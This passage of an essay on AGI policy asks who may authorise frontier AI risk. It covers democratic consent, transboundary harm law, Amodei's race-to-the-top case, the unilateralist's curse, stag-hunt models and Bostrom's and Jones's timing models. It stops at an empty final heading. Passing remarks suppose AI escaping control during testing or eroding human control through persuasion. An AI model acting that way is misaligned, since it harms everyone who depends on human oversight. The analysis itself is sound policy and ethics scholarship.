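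Amodei could reply that Anthropic makes a product and rules nobody. That would be enough for most software, but it is less convincing for a technology he has compared to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and which he thinks a competent official might describe to a head of state as the most serious national security threat in a century. Lovely asks readers to imagine an entrepreneur who was first to develop nuclear weapons and was merely open to governments having a say in their use. The comparison seems fair about who should be in charge, though it understates the benefits of AGI, which has far more peaceful uses than a bomb.

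In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks it is a mistake to let the industry shape its own regulation. Karpf says Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require other companies to adopt testing that Anthropic already does. A rule that benefits a company can still be a good rule, but if the industry writes the options and the government chooses among them, the public has authorised much less than it appears to have.

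### Whether the law already gives permission

A developer might say that the public has already decided, because the United States is a democracy whose laws let companies train frontier models, and in a free society people don't need permission for what the law allows. This reply has some force, because if inventors had to wait for a vote on every new idea, officials would have enormous power over them, and people would lose many good things a cautious majority would never have approved.

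But the law can leave people free to do something without authorising it. No statute stops a father from gambling away his daughter's college fund, but nobody would say that Congress authorised him to do it. The state won't punish him, but that doesn't mean anyone entitled to speak for his daughter accepted the loss.

Democracies prohibit some activities until a public authority permits them. An American company needs a licence before it runs a nuclear reactor and approval before it sells a new drug. Software companies have mostly not faced such rules because, until recently, hardly anyone thought software could kill everybody.

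Could a legislature's silence amount to permission? Silence sometimes does, as in an example from the philosopher A. John Simmons. A chairman tells the board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks if there are any objections. Nobody speaks, so everyone has agreed. Simmons thinks their silence counts as agreement because they know it will be taken that way, they have a set time in which to object, and they can object easily and without terrible consequences.

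Congress's silence on AGI is very different, because nobody has put the question to it with a deadline and objecting is hard. A bill must pass both chambers and then get past the president, so even a House majority that wanted to stop AGI could fail. The silence might mean that members approve, or that they are deadlocked, badly informed or busy. The US Supreme Court gave a similar reason in 1990 for reading little into congressional inaction, which usually has several equally plausible explanations. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* drew the more modest conclusion in 2025 that, without a federal law requiring safety tests, it was largely up to the companies to police themselves.

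The president's support gives the developers a better argument. Trump won an election and has made promoting advanced AI official policy, and an elected leader can speak for the public on many things without a separate vote on each. But his executive order deals mainly with cyber capabilities and leaves the decision to build with the companies. Encouraging an industry doesn't amount to examining a risk of extinction and accepting it on the country's behalf.

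The European Union comes closer, because an elected parliament considered a version of the danger, had the power to refuse, and set conditions instead. Its AI Act mentions problems of controlling AI among the risks of the most capable models, and lets developers sell those models if they assess and reduce such risks. The parliament didn't need to vote on each model, just as it doesn't vote on each aircraft. It is fair to say that Europeans have authorised the sale of these models in Europe, even if few of them knew about it, but they could not have authorised a company in California to risk the lives of people in Kenya.

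### What one country owes the others

The same limit applies to the United States and China, since even a government that its own citizens can vote out has no standing to accept a risk on behalf of foreigners. Anthropic has written that democratically elected governments should shape the rules for AI, because governments that answer to their people put checks on how powerful technology is used. That is a good reason to prefer an American regulator to an American company, but it gives a Kenyan little reason to accept the regulator's decision, because the American government doesn't answer to Kenyans.

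International law gives foreigners some protection. In the 1920s and 1930s, a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, sent sulphur dioxide down the Columbia River valley into Washington State, where it damaged crops and trees. An arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible, even though a private company owned the smelter. In its final decision, in 1941, the tribunal stated that no country has the right to use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another country, provided there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. It also ordered controls on the smelter.

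Later courts turned this into a general duty to prevent significant environmental harm across borders. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that the duty applies to climate change and binds countries whether or not they have joined the climate treaties. Countries must act with due diligence, which means they must make a serious effort but don't have to guarantee the result. A country can breach the duty by failing to regulate private companies. The court also said that judging a risk involves considering both the probability and the severity of the harm.

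This rule developed through cases about pollution and shared rivers, and there are reasons to doubt that it extends to AI. Decades of agreed science supported the climate opinion, whereas experts still dispute the chance of an AI catastrophe. Governments also disagree about whether a similar duty binds them in cyberspace. If a tribunal required clear and convincing evidence that the injury had already happened, the rule could not be used to prevent extinction.

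The best legal argument for extending it comes from draft articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. They cover activities that risk significant harm in other countries "through their physical consequences", and expressly include a low probability of disastrous harm. An AI system that released a pathogen or wrecked power grids abroad would plausibly qualify. A gradual loss of human control through persuasion and economic dependence might not, because its consequences wouldn't be physical in the ordinary sense. The articles are not a treaty, although parts of them reflect existing law.

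If the articles did apply, a government would have to require its prior authorisation for the activity, assess the risk, notify the countries likely to be affected and consult them about prevention. If they could not agree, it would have to take their interests into account but could still let the activity go ahead. Kenya would therefore be informed and heard, but would have no vote or veto. It would struggle to enforce even these rights, because neither the United States nor China accepts the International Court of Justice's general authority to hear cases against it.

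Goodin saw such limits as second best to giving everyone a vote. If a country can't let outsiders take part in its decisions, it can at least accept restrictions on what it may do to them.

### The case against a worldwide electorate

There are serious objections to a global referendum, some practical and some of principle. The case for one, which might seem to follow from everything so far, is that each person's life is at stake, so each should have one vote.

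Most people live under governments that do not hold free elections. A vote in such a country would reflect what its rulers wanted, and leaving the country out would give its people no say. Amodei's combination of elected governments would exclude the 1.4 billion people in China, who face the same risk. An agreement that included China's government would cover them, but a government they can't remove has a doubtful claim to speak for them.

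Some political philosophers also argue that a vote is democratic only if voters can hear one another's arguments and trust that today's winners will give up power when they lose. Eight billion people with no common language or media are far from meeting these conditions. Giving everyone an equal vote would also ignore differences in what they stand to gain or lose, since a person with terminal cancer has much more to gain from AGI than a healthy teenager, and future generations, who might never exist, would get no vote.

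Someone would also have to enforce the vote. A body strong enough to stop every AGI project on Earth would have to inspect data centres in countries that objected, and might become the kind of unchecked power that the argument from domination condemns. Kant rejected a world monarchy for a related reason, fearing that it would become a "soulless despotism".

These objections are strong against a world government with general powers but weaker against a treaty that covers only AGI. Governments could agree that none would permit AGI until a set number of them had accepted the safety evidence, and each could answer to its own public for its vote. Many citizens would have little influence over the result, but more than they have now.

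No such treaty exists, so if only public authority can permit the risk, nobody may take it for now. People who hold this view should openly accept that conclusion, since waiting for an authority that doesn't exist has the same effect as a ban. But a developer who accepts the argument can't make other developers wait.

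## The case for a careful developer going ahead because others will

No developer can make its rivals wait, and cautious developers rely mainly on this fact to defend building AGI. They argue that if one of them stopped, the others would carry on, and everyone might be in more danger than before. Amodei set out this defence in four essays in 2026.

Amodei starts from the claim that somebody will build AGI whatever any one company does. In January, he wrote that the formula for powerful AI is so simple that the technology almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power. If one company held back, others would build it "nearly as fast". If every company in the democracies stopped, he added, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he saw no way to convince them to stop.

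A careful company that abstains from building AI leaves others to build it. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI either denies people its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". But he also thinks rushing would be reckless, and he describes Anthropic as looking for a middle way.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger of AGI isn't fixed, so it matters who builds it. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a set chance of disaster. In his view, whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks developers can make the risks very small with the right choices.

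A careful company might also improve its rivals' practices. Amodei calls this the "race to the top", and says it doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Anthropic publishes safety methods that other companies can copy. It also attracts recruits who like one of its responsible practices, and Amodei asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it.

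There is some outside support for the idea that a careful developer can influence its competitors' safety practices. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang report that when Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators employee-like access to its systems, OpenAI made the same pledge within hours. The pseudonymous critic CA23 calls Anthropic's strategy deeply flawed in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), but still thinks the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

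Amodei says a company can do more to raise its rivals' standards if it is in the lead, but he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, and says the company would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

### The version about China

The same argument applies between countries. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei imagines a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million working on military strategy and another 10 million making drones. An army without such help, or even one only three years behind, might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment".

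A lead is also supposed to give a developer time to be careful. In January, Amodei proposed slowing China by denying it chips and the machines that make them, so that democracies would have a buffer that let them build more carefully. In its May paper, Anthropic warned that the alternative is a neck-and-neck race that erodes safety standards. It also noted that only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published safety evaluations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* (2026).

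By September, Amodei wanted everyone to slow down, but he thought American companies could do so only by as much as they were ahead of China. In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he warned that if China took the lead, its projects would run the risks that American companies were avoiding and, if they survived, could "militarily dominate democracies". Some people think even this limited slowdown is too much, including Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

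Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks what a "lead" would consist of, since a better model doesn't produce drones without factories, minerals and trained engineers. He also finds a contradiction in warning that AI might escape human control and then assuming that it will obey whichever country builds it. Amodei can be unsure whether anyone will keep control, and if someone does, it matters a great deal who, so this isn't quite a contradiction. But a lead becomes less valuable as a loss of control becomes more likely.

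A lead could even be dangerous. Bauschard cites a warning that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or attack the American effort before the advantage became permanent. The people who tell Washington that it must win also often have money at stake. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement that Alexandr Wang, chief executive of Scale AI, ran the day after attending President Trump's inauguration, with the message "America Must Win the AI War." Such financial interests are a good reason to check the claim, but they don't make it false.

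The plan to use a lead for safety work also depends on how long the lead is. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. Anthropic's lead over other companies may be even shorter, and CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month to use for safety.

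Amodei's own case also contains a tension. If chip controls can hold China back for years, China can't build AGI nearly as fast as the United States. The better the controls work, the less an American company can claim that someone else would have built it anyway.

### Counting the difference one developer makes

Replaceability is the claim that if one developer abstains, another will build AGI instead. If this is exactly true, abstaining changes nothing. Amodei makes the stronger claim that the replacement would do the job worse, so abstaining adds to the danger.

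Either way, the number that counts is a difference:

change in risk = risk if I join − risk if I abstain

If the result is negative, joining makes the world safer. This depends on more than the safety of the developer's own model, because joining may also change what everyone else does.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two careless laboratories are racing to build AGI. One of them is certain to succeed, and its AGI would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. A careful laboratory is considering joining the race. It would have a 40% chance of finishing first, and its AGI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If it joins, the total risk is 0.4 × 10% plus 0.6 × 20%, which is 16%, or 4 percentage points lower than if it stays out.

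Now suppose that a third competitor makes all three laboratories hurry and cut their testing short. The risk rises to 15% for the careful one and 30% for the others, so the total is 0.4 × 15% plus 0.6 × 30%, or 24%. The careful laboratory is still half as dangerous as its rivals, but by joining it has raised the total risk by 4 points.

| Illustrative case | Risk if the careful laboratory is first | Risk if a rival is first | Total risk | Change from abstaining |
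|---|---|---|---|---|
| It abstains | – | 20% | 20% | – |
| It joins and the pace stays the same | 10% | 20% | 16% | −4 points |
| It joins and the race speeds up | 15% | 30% | 24% | +4 points |
| It joins, the pace stays the same, and rivals copy some of its precautions | 10% | 15% | 13% | −7 points |

The last row shows the race to the top. With these numbers, joining no longer reduces the overall risk once the faster race multiplies everyone's risk by more than 1.25, or by more than about 1.54 if rivals copy the precautions. Nobody has measured how much the faster race or the copying changes the risk for the real companies, so people who agree about nearly everything else can disagree about whether Anthropic has made the world safer.

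The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the trade is bad. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that Anthropic leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards "the top", and that its idea of the top is still woefully inadequate. He also cites Amodei's admission, in a footnote, that a company can raise standards to some extent without being in the lead. If so, a company could give up some speed and keep much of the benefit.

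Shaya Zarkesh, who led Anthropic's internal research infrastructure team, came to a similar view. In an open letter of 1 December 2026, he argued that the company had accelerated the race and made cooperation harder by believing that only it could be trusted to build safe AI. Faisal (2026) reports in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* that Zarkesh had left about three months earlier, partly because he was no longer sure that Anthropic's existence made the world better off.

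The example also assumed that someone would certainly build AGI if the careful laboratory stayed out. If the chance of that were only 70%, the risk from abstaining would be 14%, and joining would raise it to 16% even without acceleration. With these numbers, the argument works only if the chance that others will go ahead is above 80%.

People have been wrong before about whether others would build a dangerous technology. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might make an enormously powerful bomb, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought it likely that Germany was already working on one, so he told colleagues and set off the British project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016)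 uses the story as an example of acting alone on a judgement about the common good.

Whether a careful developer should go ahead can also change with time. When Anthropic's founders started the company, they were deciding whether to add a competitor. Now they would be deciding whether to remove a leading one, which might do less good than never having started. Founding Anthropic may have been a mistake, and closing it now may be one too. But a company that helped create the race is partly responsible for it.

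### Whether this excuses anyone

A contract killer might truthfully say that if he had turned the job down, someone else would have killed the victim, but nobody thinks this excuses him. If AGI developers are replaceable only in this sense, their only defense to the people they endanger is that those people would have been in danger anyway. Häggström quotes a version of this defense from Altman, who said in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible."

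Lowering the risk is a much better defence. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, can take a job at a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He hates the idea, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more eagerly. Williams thought George could reasonably refuse, because a person's own projects and convictions matter as well as the results. The example doesn't show that accepting would be wrong, and many people would think better of George for slowing the work down.

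The strength of the defence depends partly on whether causing a catastrophe is worse than letting someone else cause one. In the first version of the example, the careful laboratory has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe itself (0.4 × 10%), and it reduces its rivals' share of the risk from 20% to 12%. If only the total matters, this is a gain, because the total falls from 20% to 16%. But someone who thinks the duty not to kill is stricter than the duty to stop others killing won't simply subtract the 4 points of risk the laboratory adds from the 8 it removes.

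The developer can reasonably reply that the same people are at risk either way and that going ahead lowers each person's chance of dying from 20% to 16%, so it isn't sacrificing some people to save others. If people could check that, it would be the kind of justification a developer owes them, though it wouldn't answer the complaint about who made the decision.

The defence looks worse when several developers use it at once. Suppose three equally careful laboratories each say that they would stop if the other two did. Each may be right that stopping alone would achieve nothing, yet together they create a danger that none of them wants. Each laboratory therefore has to do more than point to the others. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares says he has no confident answer about whether it is moral to build superintelligence because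 you would do it more safely. But he argues that anyone who takes on that task also takes on an even greater responsibility to do everything they can to change the circumstances.

By that standard Amodei has moved in the right direction. In January he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complained that Amodei was committing himself to racing and ruling out doing much about it. By September Amodei was asking the whole industry to slow down, though he still thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. If his view of what rivals might agree to could change that much in eight months, the claim that they will never agree is weak support for risking everyone's lives.

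### Can every laboratory be the safer one?

DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity. Häggström, drawing on an earlier history, writes that OpenAI then grew out of similar ideals and a distrust of DeepMind. Distrust of OpenAI led to the founding of Anthropic and later xAI. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei recalled that he and his colleagues at OpenAI had realised the technology would be so significant that "we really needed to get it right."

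These laboratories can't all be the safest, but several could still have been right to join, because a new laboratory lowers the overall risk if it is safer than the ones it displaces, leaving aside any effect on speed. OpenAI could have been safer than DeepMind, and Anthropic safer than OpenAI. However, each founding also added a well-funded competitor. Attempts to put AGI in safer hands, motivated by distrust of other developers, have produced a four-way race, and a fifth group of worried researchers could use the same reasoning to join it.

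Founders are also poor judges of how careful they are. People who doubt they would do better than the existing companies mostly don't start one, so those who do probably include many who overrate themselves. Success then gives them more reason to believe they are careful. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei warns about, and was preparing to go public while boasting of a $30 trillion potential market.

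Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still be "insufficient to meet the moment". Whether the safest developer is safe enough depends largely on what would make it stop. Harlan Stewart, quoted in Mowshowitz's review of Amodei's January 2026 essay, noticed that Anthropic's position on this seemed to have changed. In 2023 the company said it should assume that safety might be extremely hard until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. In the 2026 essay, Amodei wanted stronger evidence of imminent danger before supporting much more significant action. A developer that claims to be careful because it is willing to stop shouldn't need proof of danger before stopping.

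### The unilateralist's curse

With AGI, any one of several actors can do something that affects everybody. Bostrom and colleagues showed that such things happen too often if each actor decides alone, even when all of them care only about the common good. They call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the "winner's curse" in auctions, where everybody else thought the item was worth less than the winner did. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, sums up the winner's curse as the danger that whoever wins an item has paid too much for it.

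Suppose a project would do harm, with a true value of −1. Each actor estimates the value and goes ahead only if the estimate is above zero. The estimates are unbiased, but their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An actor goes ahead only after overestimating the value by more than one standard deviation, which happens about 16% of the time.

One actor therefore holds back with a probability of 84%. If there are five, and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.84 multiplied by itself five times, or 42%. That leaves a 58% chance that at least one goes ahead. In general,

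P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the chance that a single actor wrongly decides to act, n is the number of actors, and P is the chance that somebody acts. Four actors are enough to take P past 50%, and with ten it reaches 83%. The average opinion in the group may be quite accurate, but the most optimistic member makes the decision.

A careful developer can object that the model assumes the project has the same value whoever carries it out, whereas Anthropic's whole case is that it matters who does. But the curse can apply there too. Suppose ten groups consider founding a safer laboratory, and any new laboratory would make the race more dangerous. If each group has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that it would help, there is again an 83% chance that at least one goes ahead.

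The figures also depend on the errors being independent. If all ten groups thought alike, they would make the same mistake together or not at all, and the chance of at least one error would be 16%. If they fell into two like-minded camps, it would be 29%. AI researchers read the same papers and move between the same companies, so the true figure for ten groups is probably well below 83%. Money has the opposite effect. If the hope of profit raised each actor's chance of misjudging the project to 30%, five independent actors would be enough to reach 83%.

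Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies for the unilateralist's curse. The actors could share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, though they may still disagree afterwards. Each actor could also ask how good the project would look if everyone else had judged it a bad idea. In one version of their model, an actor should go ahead only if it estimates the project's value at above 0.54 when there are two actors, or above 1 when there are four.

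If that is too much to ask of real people, the actors could defer to the group by obeying existing laws, holding a majority vote, or imagining how a vote would go. They needn't change their minds to do this, hence the paper's slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought."

Deferring to the law works badly across borders, because the country most in favor of the project is also the most likely to allow it. A vote among those able to build AGI would also be biased toward building it, because people who thought it too dangerous may never have started a laboratory and so would have no vote. Bostrom and colleagues mention this problem and say there may be a moral case for including everyone the project affects, but they leave the question open.

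The unilateralist's curse also applies to people who want to stop AI. Suppose ten groups are each able to sabotage a data centre, and all of them care only about humanity's survival. Even if most judge that an attack would discredit the case for regulation or provoke a war, one group that disagrees can go ahead alone. A government considering a strike on another country's AI project should be just as suspicious of its own confidence. Bostrom and colleagues apply the same reasoning to blocking a good project, as when one country vetoes a treaty that the rest support. A company that merely declines to build AGI is in a different position, because it doesn't prevent anyone else from building it.

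*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, defends people who act without society's consent. Bostrom and colleagues had already discussed a strong example, Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most others with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom's group accepts that such people may have done more good than harm overall, but suspects that we remember the successes better than the failures. The record is also a poor guide to AGI, because people could recover from most of those failures but not from extinction.

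The curse gives developers a reason to believe that somebody will go ahead and that one developer can do little by holding back alone. In the example with ten independent actors, if one resolves never to act, the chance that somebody acts falls only from 83% to 79%. Restraint achieves much more if the others join in, so a developer needs to know whether they would.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

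Landemore and Tang think the AI race is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how people often describe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by letting the other down, though both would do better if they cooperated. In a stag hunt, named after a story of Rousseau's, hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. If one runs off after a hare, that hunter gets a small meal and the rest go hungry. Every hunter would rather have a share of the stag, so a hunter chases a hare only after losing faith in the others.

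Suppose two laboratories can either race or pace themselves, meaning they limit how fast their AI improves without halting its development. The games can differ in just one respect: whether a laboratory would rather get ahead of a rival that is pacing itself or pace itself too. The numbers below are invented, and higher is better.

| What happens | Value to this laboratory in a prisoner's dilemma | Value to this laboratory in a stag hunt |
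|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 3 | 4 |
| It races and the other paces | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It paces and the other races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each laboratory does better by racing, whatever the other does, so a promise to go slowly means little unless someone enforces it. A laboratory is right to say that its rivals would take advantage of its restraint. But this explains only why racing is good for the laboratory. The public isn't one of the players, and a factory owner who poisons a river because competitors do gives the people downstream no reason to accept it. Häggström compares the companies' behaviour to always defecting in such games, and calls it antisocial. If this is the right model, the companies should welcome a law that binds them all.

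In the stag hunt, a laboratory has this excuse only while it has reason to expect its rival to race. If q is the chance that the rival will pace, pacing is worth 4q on average, and racing is worth 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q. Pacing is better when q is above one half, so a laboratory that is this confident in its rival has no excuse for racing, even a selfish one. A less confident laboratory should find out what its rival would do and make its own conduct easy to check.

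The leaders of the largest American laboratories now say they want to pace AI development. When Amodei called for this in September 2026, Altman agreed within hours, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right." These statements don't prove much, because a laboratory that secretly meant to race would also want its rivals to slow down. Landemore and Tang therefore ask for verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit evaluators, which is a start, but a rival has little reason to trust inspectors whom the companies choose and who apply the companies' own thresholds.

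Whether governments are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on what they believe about the danger. A government that thinks AGI will be easy to control, and that the first country to have it will dominate the rest, would prefer to race even if its rival slowed down, as in the prisoner's dilemma. A government that expects reckless development to end in disaster even for the winner is in a stag hunt. In testimony to Congress, Beall (2025) wanted the United States to compete hard with China in AI generally, but said that the race to superintelligence "cannot be won – only survived", and that a deal might be possible if both sides could verify it.

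Landemore and Tang call the race between countries the "best excuse" for the race between companies, because American companies and officials argue against binding rules by saying that China would win. That excuse would be much weaker if China were willing to slow down too. Häggström thinks Chinese leaders are probably no keener than American ones to destroy the world, and the Center for American Progress saw signs in 2026 of an opening for talks about losing control of AI. The White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though it wouldn't show either government how fast the other is developing AI.

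## The case that delay costs lives too

If China and every AI laboratory agreed to slow down, about 170,000 people would still die each day, and some of them might have lived if AGI had come sooner. People with leukaemia, for example, would have no more say over the slowdown than most people have over the development of AGI.

People who argue this way can accept that AGI might kill everyone, but they deny that leaving it unbuilt is a neutral choice that needs no justification.

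Nick Bostrom, one of the philosophers who described the unilateralist's curse, makes the case most fully in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He is answering Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since everyone alive is going to die anyway. He compares the choice about AGI to a heart patient's choice about a bypass operation, and thinks Russian roulette is the wrong comparison. The patient might die on the table, but will probably die within months without the surgery.

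### What a year costs

About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, roughly 0.75%. Suppose that AGI, if it went well, would end all those deaths. A year's delay would then cost 62 million lives. But it would also save lives if safety researchers used the year to make extinction less likely, because each percentage point off the risk is worth 82 million existing lives on average. The two effects balance when

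cut in extinction risk = 62 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.75 percentage points

So a year that brought the risk down from 10% to 9% would save more people than it cost, and a year that brought it down only to 9.5% would not. (Strictly, the break-even point at a 10% risk is just under 0.7 points, because AGI can't save anyone if it kills everyone.)

The answer depends heavily on what AGI would do and on who counts.

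| Assumption | Cut in risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AGI ends all deaths | 0.75 points |
| AGI prevents half of them | 0.38 points |
| AGI prevents one in ten | 0.08 points |
| AGI gives everyone ten more years | 0.15 points |
| AGI ends all deaths, but 500 trillion future people count too | 0.00001 points |

The fourth row measures losses in years of life instead of lives. An average person has about 40 years left, so if AGI would add ten, each person would lose 50 years in an extinction, while someone who dies during the delay would lose only the extra ten.

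The last row uses the astronomer Carl Sagan's estimate of how many people might live if humanity lasts another ten million years. Torres (2025) cites it in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* while contrasting two views of why extinction would be bad. Torres holds that it would be bad only because of the suffering and early deaths of the people alive at the time, but still thinks the deaths alone are a very strong reason to prevent it. The other view is that the loss of everything that would have come later matters as well, perhaps far more. The philosopher Derek Parfit held this view, and thought the difference between 99% and 100% of humanity dying was much greater than the difference between peace and 99% dying.

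Counting future people doesn't always favour delay, though, because what matters is how delay changes total existential risk. McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that superintelligence could reduce other existential risks, such as those from engineered pathogens. If those risks are large compared with the risk from AI, waiting makes extinction more likely.

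Delaying AGI would lead to deaths even if its cures took years to reach patients. If the lag were ten years, a one-year delay would result in the deaths of people who would otherwise have been saved in the eleventh year.

### Bostrom's models

Bostrom considers only people who are already alive. His simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligent medicine would keep everyone's chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which works out at a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, people can expect to live longer with a launch when

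(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to the average life, x would have to be below 33%.

Few people want to rule out superintelligence forever. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, by Bostrom's account, seem to favour building it after a very long delay. So his next model, which asks how long to wait, matters more. In it, safety work reduces the risk a little each year, and the best time to launch is

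t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after AGI. If t comes out at zero or less, the best time is now.

If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is zero for an initial risk of 5%, eight months for 20% and nine years for 50%. The best delay is shorter if safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because a short wait is enough. With a 95% risk and no safety progress, launching immediately still comes out best.

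The eight-month figure seems inconsistent with the break-even calculation. A 20% risk that falls by a tenth in a year drops two percentage points, well over the 0.75 needed to justify waiting. The two results differ because they use different death rates. Bostrom turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, but most people die old, and the real rate across the world's population is less than a third of that. Putting 0.75% into his formula extends the delay from eight months to about eleven years. That is probably a little too long, since the people waiting would grow older and die at a higher rate, but even a 1% rate gives more than eight years. Under Bostrom's moral assumptions, a 20% risk could therefore justify waiting for most of a decade.

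He makes the model more realistic in several ways. People may care less about the distant future, or value their next ten years more than ten years a millennium from now, and in his results both tend to lengthen the wait. A better life after AGI shortens it. With moderate values for all three, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, it is worth waiting 8.4 years, after which the launch still has about a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

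Bostrom also suggests that safety work would go fastest once researchers had a real AGI to study, hence his slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, where AGI is five years away and the risk is 20%, the best plan, if it were possible, would be to build AGI at once, test it for 1.3 years and launch it 3.7 years ahead of schedule. But Bostrom assumed these rates of safety progress and had no way to measure them. The plan also needs someone who can hold back a finished AGI while rivals catch up, and it offers no protection against a system that escapes during testing.

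He says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and lists fourteen ways a pause could backfire, including driving research underground and leaving a stock of unused chips that makes later progress more sudden. Readers may overlook that caveat. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026), under a heading that ended "so we should go for it".

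### Jones's gamble

Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of human extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. In the first model of *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of causing human extinction. Jones says he made up the risk figures to show how the trade-off works.

The answer depends on how quickly extra money stops making people better off. Economists often assume logarithmic utility, meaning that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. On that assumption, society should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much wellbeing as the one before, wellbeing has a ceiling, and society should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4%. If the yearly risk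 is 2% instead of 1%, society shouldn't use the AI at all on either assumption.

In Jones's second model, the risk of extinction occurs once, at the start, and AI may also halve the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year. The table shows the largest chance of extinction worth accepting in this model.

| How fast extra consumption loses value (Jones's γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption |
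|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 (logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because people who already live well have little to gain from more wealth. Longer life can justify a much bigger risk because it is the same kind of good that extinction would take away. This supports Bostrom's decision to base the case on medicine rather than wealth.

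These limits, like Bostrom's 97%, compare using AI with never using it. A 29% limit doesn't mean anyone should accept a 29% risk this year if waiting a year would lower it to 20%. Jones acknowledges that waiting for a lower risk may be best, but leaves that option out of the model.

He also notes that his calculation treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, and that many people would disagree. Bostrom's simple model does the same. It would count killing 96% of people, chosen by lottery, as an improvement if the other 4% could then live for 1,400 years, because average remaining life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56. Almost everyone would call that monstrous, so life expectancy can't be all that matters, even for people who think only the living count.

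### Would people accept the gamble?

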